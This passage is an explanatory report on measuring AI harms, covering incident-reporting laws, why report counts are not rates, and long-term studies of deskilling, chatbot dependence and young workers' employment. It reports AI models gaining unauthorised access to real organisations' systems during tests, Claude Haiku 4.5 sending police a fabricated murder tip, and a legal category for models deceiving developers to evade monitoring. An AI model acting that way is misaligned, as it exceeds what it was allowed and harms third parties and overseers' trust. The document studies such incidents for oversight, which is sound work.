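| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers report critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |

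Under the EU Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The start date for Article 73 is uncertain because the article has little to apply to without the rules for high-risk systems, which the European Commission proposed postponing in November 2025. Under the proposal, those rules would start by December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

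California's definition is much narrower. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to. They must report four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident
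- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an amendment limited some of these categories to events that actually cause harm. As a result, the first category doesn't cover a theft of model weights unless the theft leads to death or injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is stricter, because companies that sign it agree to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within five days.

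The California law requires the reporting form to collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't require the model's version or how much people were using it, so unless the state asks for more, even officials who can read every report couldn't calculate a rate from them. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first annual summary, with anonymised and combined figures, is due on January 1, 2027.

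### Why counts are not rates

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = amount of use × true rate × share reported

Suppose a company's AI assistant handles a million sessions in its first year, one session in 1,000 harms someone, and users report a tenth of these incidents. The company receives 100 reports that year and 200 the next. The table shows three of the many possible explanations (all figures are invented).

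| | Sessions | Incidents per 1,000 sessions | Share reported | Incidents | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Use quadruples and the rate halves | 4 million | 0.5 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| Only the share reported doubles | 1 million | 1 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Only the rate doubles | 1 million | 2 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |

Suppose reports of harm from an AI assistant double. If use has quadrupled and the share of harms reported is unchanged, the rate of harm per session has halved, although twice as many people are harmed in total. A developer needs the rate to decide whether an update worked, and a health service needs the total to plan for injuries. If only the share reported has doubled, perhaps because the company added a "report a problem" button, the company is learning about more of the harm but the amount of harm hasn't changed. Any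 count that depends on what people choose to disclose can rise in this way, including counts of layoffs that companies blame on AI.

The incident rate also depends on the unit of use. Suppose an agent causes ten incidents in 1,000 sessions of ten actions each. A later version takes on longer jobs and causes 50 incidents in 1,000 sessions of 100 actions each. The rate per session has risen from 1% to 5%, but the rate per action has fallen from 0.1% to 0.05%. Both rates are correct, so a company that publishes only one can choose the one that makes its agent look safer.

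The share reported is usually the hardest of the three to find out, but an audit can estimate it. In the hospital where the assistant drafts discharge letters, staff report 40 letters with a medication error in a month. Pharmacists check a random sample of that month's letters and find 30 with errors, ten of which staff had reported. Staff therefore report about a third of errors, and the true total is about 40 ÷ (10/30), or 120. With only 30 errors in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from roughly 80 to 210, but the estimate is still much better than assuming that staff reported every error.

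### Records that companies must plan before release

The amount of use is often hard to look up afterwards. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes what goes wrong when people compare systems using records made for regulators. Its example is self-driving cars. Companies that tested these cars in California had to report disengagements, which are moments when the automated system hands over control or a human takes it. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads may report fewer of them than one that tests in a busy city centre, even if its software is worse.

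US crash reports have a similar problem. Several reports can describe the same crash, companies differ in how much they learn about crashes, and the reports don't include how many miles each company's cars drove. Lin and colleagues contrast these reports with a study that compared crashes involving Waymo's cars over 7.14 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers. Such a comparison is stronger, but it holds only for similar roads and conditions. The study also depended on mileage data from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. The most severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in their rate would take hundreds of millions of miles.

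Lin and colleagues warn that if a developer doesn't record use, failures and operating conditions from the beginning, it may be unable to recover them later. For an AI agent that browses the web, a developer following this advice would log at least:

- the model version, instructions and safeguards in each run
- whether the agent had live internet access, and which tools it could use
- the chances it had to fail, such as every form it could have submitted, as well as the forms it did submit
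- what happened next, or a way for the affected organisation to report back

Their paper makes its case by argument without an experiment, and they acknowledge that the approach may need changes outside driving. But Anthropic ran into almost exactly this problem in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It missed a fourth case, from January, which was in another set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet, although Claude's instructions said there was no connection. Anthropic therefore had no accurate list of the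 runs in which a break-in was possible, and could correct the error only because it had kept the transcripts.

It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

Dividing incidents by transcripts gives one in 47,000 for the first search and one in 120 million for the second, but neither is a useful rate. The second total includes a huge number of transcripts in which Claude had no way to reach anyone's system, and counting them makes the model look safer than it is. The result still offers some reassurance that Anthropic hasn't overlooked many similar cases. However, a search that misses 30% of such incidents would find all four known ones about a quarter of the time (0.7^4 = 0.24).

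### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In July 2026, an automated process at Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a police tip form. The model sent a message written as if by someone who recalled seeing a person "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description.

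According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, and Anthropic itself did not know about the tip for the first 72.

A stricter reporting deadline would have made little difference. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and Anthropic took nine. The tip doesn't appear to meet the state's definition of a critical safety incident anyway, since it caused no death, injury or catastrophe. To shorten the delay, Anthropic would have had to detect the tip sooner, for example by checking each form on the day its models submitted it.

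Long detection delays also distort trends. Suppose 30 incidents happen every month and each takes 72 days to discover. A chart drawn on September 30 would show 30 incidents for June, about 20 for July, and none for August or September. Readers could wrongly credit the drop to a safety measure introduced in July. Publishing the date of each incident and the date of its discovery would let them see that the counts for recent months are incomplete.

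The police who received a false tip from Anthropic's Claude could not have reported the incident, because they didn't know about it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip had gone to spam and nobody had investigated it. The police found it in their records only after Anthropic contacted them. When an AI system's output looks like an ordinary message from a person, victims may report close to none of the incidents, and detection then depends on the developer looking for them.

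Counting this case in a database would not reveal the gap in the model's instructions or how close the tip came to doing harm. The instructions barred the model from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Officials didn't explain why the tip went to spam, so outsiders can't tell whether the next one would too. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change.

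Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it is confident in its monitoring. It has also built tools that blocked all the cases it described in testing. Testing on known cases is a sensible first check, but a fairer test would use kinds of misbehaviour that the tools' designers had not seen.

### What drug safety offers

Drug regulators have worked for decades with reports that cover an unknown share of harms. One method they use is looking for products with an unusual mix of complaints. Suppose 40 of the 200 reports about one AI medical assistant concern wrong doses, compared with 60 of the 1,200 reports about all other assistants. The shares are 20% and 5%, and their ratio, called the proportional reporting ratio, is 4. Regulators often treat a ratio of at least 2 as a signal worth investigating if there are at least three reports of the problem and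 the result passes a statistical check against chance.

This method doesn't require knowing how much the assistant is used. If the assistant had ten times as many users, its dose reports and its other reports would both rise about tenfold, and the ratio would stay the same. But the method doesn't give a rate, and publicity can distort the ratio. If a television programme about dose errors prompts that assistant's users to report them, the ratio rises even though the assistant is no more dangerous.

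AI would be harder to monitor through incident reports than medicines are. Patients usually know what they took, and pharmacies count prescriptions, but someone who uses an AI product may never know which version of the model they used. Reports would need to record the product, the model version and the date, which the company could attach automatically when a user presses a report button.

### What aviation offers

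In the United States, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an accidental violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Separate investigators examine accidents to find their causes rather than assign blame.

California's SB 53 also protects some AI reporting. It forbids retaliation against employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, according to the National Law Review. But it doesn't protect a company that admits its own mistake. Extending aviation's protection to companies is harder to justify, because a company can profit from taking risks in a way that a pilot can't. A regulator might limit the protection to near misses that a company reports promptly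 and fixes.

Investigators would have an advantage over aviation investigators because they can rerun the model. They could repeat the Philadelphia task 1,000 times with the same model version, the same instructions and a copy of the police webpage. If the model sent a false tip in 20 runs, and in none after they added a rule against submitting forms, they would have a rough rate for that task and good evidence about the cause. This works only if the developer has kept the old version and the full record of the original run.

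The comparison with aviation is weaker in other ways. Pilots usually notice when something has gone wrong, and aviation authorities have good counts of flights. A safety reporting system is also unlikely to get many reports from people who deliberately misuse AI, since they have good reason to stay silent.

### Incentives not to report

Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. During a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini model got into three companies' websites by guessing, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to an article that Bot Mutiny summarises. Google says the model stopped each time.

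Fines may not change this calculation much. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so if a company thinks it has a 10% chance of getting caught hiding an incident, the expected fine is at most $100,000. That is 0.02% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the law counts a developer as large. The company would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation if the concealment came out.

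A company can also keep its incident count low by not looking for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth break-in by going back through its transcripts, and it got bad headlines for disclosing the false tip. A competitor that never searched would have a cleaner record. Regulators could discourage this by requiring companies to publish the size and method of their searches alongside the number of incidents. Readers could then distinguish a company that found four incidents in 481 million transcripts from one that reported none because it hadn't searched.

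## Following the same people over years

Incident reports record events, but some effects of AI never produce one. A doctor who relies on AI may slowly get worse at spotting tumours without it, and no single missed tumour would reveal the decline. A pupil may hand in better homework all year while understanding less of it. People may also come to depend on a chatbot emotionally, or see less of their friends because they talk to it instead. To detect such changes, researchers have to measure people more than once and test their skills without AI at least some of the time.

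### Three designs

In a panel study, researchers measure the same people repeatedly. FRAME's standing panels could be used this way if their members stayed for years. Suppose 1,000 adults take a writing test every year without using AI. Scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between a person's scores in successive years is 0.8 (all figures are invented). The standard error of the average yearly change is then √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) × 10/√1,000, or 0.2 points. Testing a different 1,000 adults each year would give √2 × 10/√1,000, or about 0.45 points. The panel's estimate is more than twice as precise, but it can't establish on its own that AI caused a change, because everyone in the panel is also a year older.

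Introducing an AI tool in random order helps separate its effect from other changes over time. Suppose 12 hospitals want the same tool, and a lottery decides which three get it now and which get it after six, 12 or 18 months. After six months, doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen from 28% to 24% in the first three hospitals and from 28% to 27% in the nine still waiting. The estimated effect of the tool is a fall of three percentage points, because the rate also fell by one point in the hospitals without it. The comparison ends after 18 months, when the last hospitals get the tool.

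Researchers can also test directly for lost skill by taking the AI away and comparing people's performance with what it was before they had it. They still need a comparison group that never had the AI, because people improve with practice and lose skill for other reasons.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. As part of a randomized trial, the centres then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

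The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, from about three months before and three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If AI caused the fall, part of the benefit measured in the trials that made these tools popular could have come from doctors doing worse without AI after being exposed to it. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI. That was higher than the 22.4% they found on days without it, but no better than the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced.

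The before-and-after comparison wasn't randomized, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity. The centres went from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking.

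The patients' recorded age and sex explain little of the fall in the detection rate. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the older group's share fell from 55% to 49%, which fits the published totals, the rate would drop by about 1.2 points. The share of men rose, which would add back about half a point. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so an unrecorded difference between patients could explain more of the fall. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their rates in the first three months were high by chance.

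*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
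| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss is temporary, perhaps because doctors pay less attention when they are used to having help. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, which would fit a loss confined mostly to small polyps.

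The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. There is even less evidence from the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

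### Four weeks with a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomized trial of chatbots' emotional effects, published as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

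On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the difference, because the researchers randomized the kind of chatbot and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. A break-up in the second week, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot, and adjusting for answers from before the break-up can't correct for that. The researchers also took the starting score for dependence after a week of use, so the baseline includes any dependence that formed in the first few days.

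Even the comparison between voice and text is less reliable than random assignment would normally make it. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice were less dependent than people with text. But the engaging voice led people to talk for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Someone who types for six minutes may be a keener user than someone who talks to an engaging voice for the same time, so adjusting for time could make text look worse than it is.

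A follow-up trial could randomly assign people to five minutes of use a day, 30 minutes a day or a waiting list. This would directly test the effect of heavier use, though an ethics board might limit how much use researchers could assign. It would also cover more of the levels of use that worry people, because the average participant in the original trial talked for only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28.

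### Pupils after the AI is gone

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version with instructions designed to protect learning.

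Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor version. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only textbooks, which would turn a score of 60 into about 50. Pupils who had used the tutor version largely avoided this loss.

The researchers think pupils relied on the chatbot instead of learning to do the work themselves. The tutor group also practised with a chatbot and did much better, which makes it less likely that practising on a laptop prepared pupils badly for an exam on their own. GPT-4's own mistakes may have taught some pupils a wrong method. The experiment measured the result of only a few hours' use. Over a year, pupils might learn to use a chatbot more sensibly, or they might rely on it more.

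Later evidence is more mixed. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed it in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026). Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, only 52 (3%) met their standard for testing cause and effect. That share makes the field look worse than it is, because many of the other papers never set out to test causes. Among the 868 newest papers, 201 were randomized trials or close substitutes, and 32 of those (16%) met the standard. A language model did the first screening, so the reviewers may have missed some good studies.

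Walker and colleagues found that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when it produces the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. Some US studies found gains that lasted three days to a week. None of the 52 papers establishes whether gains last longer.

Counting favourable studies doesn't fill this gap. The economist David Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, read 75 studies and classed 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. Deming takes some comfort from the 14 studies known to have registered their plans in advance, nine of which (64%) were also positive. But with so few studies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 87%, too wide to rule out that researchers left many disappointing results unpublished. Summaries of this literature may also be unreliable. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses,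 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws in studies that pool the results of others.

### What goes wrong over several years

People drop out of long studies, often not at random. Suppose 200 of 1,000 chatbot users become dependent on the chatbot. Half of those 200 stop answering the researchers' questions, but only a fifth of the other 800 do. The researchers then find 100 dependent users among the remaining 740, or 13.5% instead of 20%. They can compare the early answers of people who left with those of people who stayed, and follow some of the missing people through school or health records. Neither method helps much with a problem that started after a person's last answer and doesn't appear in those records.

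The model might change during a short trial, and it almost certainly will over several years. The Norwegian researchers used the same version of their software for more than three years, the whole length of their study, but a company that runs a chatbot is unlikely to leave it unchanged for that long. A ten-year study therefore has to record which systems people used and when.

Unexposed comparison groups also disappear. Researchers running short trials already struggle to find people who will work without AI, and teenagers in a long study would have to avoid it for years. Even those who did would be exposed indirectly, through classmates who use it and teachers who have changed the homework because of it.

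When researchers can no longer compare people, they can sometimes compare tasks instead. Walker and colleagues describe a study that did this on a US maths platform, where students could easily paste text problems into a chatbot but not graph problems. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising text problems relative to graph problems, and did relatively worse on the text problems in supervised tests. A change in the student body is a poor explanation, because it would probably have affected both kinds of problem. But newer models can read graphs, so researchers are losing this comparison too.

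### Whether findings outlast the model

The Turkish experiment took place in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025, by which time GPT-4 was out of date. A study of ten years of use will describe systems that nobody runs any more. One reply is that the kind of use matters more than the model. If copying answers stops pupils learning, it should do so whichever model wrote the answers.

The education studies give this reply some support. Research published at least two years after the Turkish experiment took place, presumably often using newer models, found that Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test. It also found that US college students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better ones, but lost the advantage when they later wrote without it.

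The evidence that AI helps when it explains material is weaker. Several studies found no gain over ordinary study materials. Unlike the Turkish pupils, US students who used general chatbots to learn unfamiliar topics did better on later unaided tests, but they were also older and had different tasks. In one of these studies, an exploratory analysis linked how students used AI to what they learned, but it can't show that the kind of use caused the difference.

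A trial could test whether an old finding applies to a new model by varying both the model and the kind of use. In an invented example, pupils who used an old model score 50 on a later unaided exam if it gave them answers and 60 if it gave only hints. With a new model, the scores are 49 and 60. The gap is about the same, so a school could reasonably apply the old finding to the new model. If the new model explained its answers so well that pupils who received them scored 58, the old finding would no longer hold. Researchers would need continued access to the old model, which is easiest if they can run it themselves.

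AI's overall effect on a generation can change even if the effect of each kind of use stays the same, because people may shift from one kind of use to another. For example, if better models lead more pupils to have AI do whole assignments, average learning could fall. Long studies therefore have to keep measuring how people use AI as well as how it affects them.

### The AI Century Study and its baseline

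In March 2026, the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a US non-profit, announced a 100-year study in *AIR Launches the AI Century Study*. AIR plans to follow children who are growing up with AI, and their families, through school, work and civic life. AIR's *The AI Century Study* describes repeated surveys and interviews, combined with education, employment and health records where appropriate. AIR's announcements so far give no sample size or start date.

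In October, AIR appointed the neuroscientist Gaya Dowling to lead the study. Dowling previously directed a US study of brain development that has followed nearly 12,000 young people for ten years at a cost of $500 million, or about $42,000 each. AIR itself began a long-term study of high-school students in 1960, and researchers still use the data, including to study dementia.

Keeping participants will be hard. If 3% leave each year, 40% will remain after 30 years (0.97^30 = 0.40). A more basic limit is that AIR will observe people's use of AI without trying to change it, so other differences between people could explain what it finds. Children who use AI tutors, for example, may have richer parents or better schools, and adjusting for income and postcode won't remove every such difference. If some participants' schools introduced AI in a random order, AIR could get stronger evidence by recording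 the dates, without running an experiment itself.

Researchers can find exam results and earnings in official records decades later. They can't go back and find out how well a child wrote at eight without help. Nor can they rely on memory, since METR's developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work after only weeks. A useful baseline would include at least:

- samples of writing, arithmetic and problem-solving done without AI
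- friendships, loneliness and sleep, ideally before a child starts using chatbots regularly
- the age at which a person first used AI, and whether it usually explains things or does the work
- the products and model versions people use, with some saved conversations if they consent

Many adults already use AI, so it is too late to collect a baseline from before they started. Nearly half the participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial were using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week before the trial began. Young children are the main group for whom researchers can still collect this baseline.

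The next cohort of the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth could do part of this sooner. Data collection begins in 2027, and the survey's designers are already developing and testing the questionnaire. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*, argues for adding questions about AI use while there is still time. If the first round leaves them out, researchers could ask about current AI use in 2030, but they would have to rely on participants' memories of their use in 2027.

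## Attributing changes in society to AI

Long-run studies follow particular people, but some questions concern whole populations, such as whether AI has made it harder for young people to find work. Official statistics record how many people have jobs, though employment changes for many reasons. To attribute part of an observed change to AI is to claim that AI caused it and give the reasoning for that claim.

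Comparing figures from before and after AI spread isn't enough to show that AI caused a change. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then, US interest rates had been rising since March, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a tax change that year had stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. Any of these could have reduced the number of programming jobs in 2023.

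Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be just as misleading. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that Danish workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to, but that the whole gap existed before ChatGPT was released.

### Difference-in-differences step by step

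Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. Researchers take the change in a group that AI is likely to affect and subtract the change in a group that it should affect less:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Employment studies often form these groups by occupational exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The table shows invented figures for workers aged 22 to 25 in one country.

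| Occupations | Two years before AI | Just before AI | Two years after | Change after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure | 190,000 | 200,000 | 190,000 | −5% |
| Low exposure | 285,000 | 300,000 | 315,000 | +5% |

The estimated effect is −5 − 5 = −10 percentage points. If the high-exposure occupations had also grown by 5%, they would employ 210,000 young people, 20,000 more than they do.

This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the groups grew at the same rate before AI. Here both grew by 5.3% in the two years before AI, which supports the assumption. If the high-exposure occupations had instead shrunk from 210,000 to 200,000 in those years, the two growth rates would already have differed by 10 points, and the same gap after AI arrived would not be evidence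 of an effect.

Researchers can also use the earlier years to choose between comparing percentage changes and comparing raw numbers. Before AI, the high-exposure occupations added 10,000 workers and the others added 15,000, so the two groups' growth was parallel only in percentage terms. Comparing raw numbers would give a shortfall of 25,000 jobs instead of 20,000.

Even a perfect match in earlier years can't prove the assumption, because something else might have affected the exposed occupations at the same time as AI. So researchers also look for people whom another possible cause should affect but AI might not, and they repeat the analysis without the industries which that cause affected most.

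### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divided occupations into five groups ranked by exposure to AI.

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

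Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no employment shortfall comparable to that of young workers, which counts against explanations that should have hurt everyone in those jobs. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in these occupations didn't leave their jobs more often. It is also concentrated in occupations where people tend to have Anthropic's Claude do a task for them rather than help them with it.

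Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, far less than the 19% might suggest. The exposed occupations employed about 57% of the age group in 2022, and growth in other occupations offset most of their losses. Employment across all ages rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence that AI has displaced workers across the whole economy.

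### The rival explanations

To test for other causes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, at firms with records going back to 2018. They then adjusted for other differences between the occupations. The intervals below are calculated from their published standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
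|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Iscenko and Millet (2026) suggested interest rates as an alternative explanation. Adjusting for interest rates changes almost nothing, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work, and it doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones.

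The tax change and over-hiring by technology companies should mainly have affected programmers and technology firms, but leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. The wider pandemic boom is harder to rule out. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but a simple return to normal wouldn't explain the other 17.

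Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, or demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may be best at the knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. No occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35% graduates, so the effects of education and AI are hard to separate in this data.

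The timing of the decline is also uncertain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that when they adjust for each firm's overall hiring, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall.

The result may not hold outside ADP's clients either. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the discrepancy.

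### Employers in Denmark

The American study compares occupations and has no data on which firms use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard compared employers instead. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

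Humlum and Vestergaard found that earnings and hours changed no differently for chatbot users than for other workers, and they can rule out average effects larger than 2%. Total hours also followed a similar trend at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't.

Denmark has had a similar decline in early-career jobs in several exposed occupations, but employers who encouraged chatbot use did not drive it. Encouragement could have lowered the early-career share of a workplace's employment by at most a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so the largest possible contribution to the national figure is 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. The national share fell by about 0.6 points, so encouragement explains at most about a quarter of the decline.

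Encouraging workers to use chatbots is a fairly weak treatment. About 7% of workers used them daily where the employer did nothing, compared with 18% where it only encouraged use and 28% where it also provided training and its own chatbot. The workplaces being compared therefore differ in daily use by roughly 11 to 21 percentage points. If only daily use affects staffing, a 2% difference in staffing between these workplaces could correspond to a 10% to 18% difference between a workplace where nobody uses chatbots daily and one where everyone does.

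Later evidence from France shows much the same pattern as Denmark's. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

Another test is whether unemployment has risen among recent graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses US survey data up to August 2026 and finds no significant rise in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result is the same when it also counts people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and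 works in a shop is still employed.

### What would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree less than they appear to in headlines. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe their findings as patterns, not estimates of AI's effect, though they give several reasons to suspect that AI plays a meaningful part. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that early-career employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, but suggest that the wider economy could be responsible, or that firms may have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI.

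If firms did stop hiring because they expected AI to do the work, both studies could be right. A firm that hasn't adopted AI could cut its graduate intake as much as one that has, and comparing the two would show no difference. The dates also matter, because the Danish records end in December 2024, only about a year after the American decline became significant in the stricter analysis, and both AI and the American gap have grown since.

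Extending the Danish comparison to 2026 would therefore be very informative. In the United States, researchers would need to know which firms use AI, but ADP's records are anonymous and nobody can match them to data on adoption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal source would record everyone's employment, age and occupation at frequent intervals.

The explanations also predict different things. If AI is replacing junior staff, the gap should be widest at firms that use it most for junior work, and should grow when they adopt better models. If disrupted schooling during the pandemic is responsible, the gap should shrink as less affected students enter the labour market. If high interest rates caused the decline, hiring should recover some time after rates fall. Even data on firms' AI use would leave some doubt, because firms that adopt AI early may already have been planning to hire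 fewer people. A large employer could remove that doubt by introducing AI to its branches in random order and recording the age of everyone it hires.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

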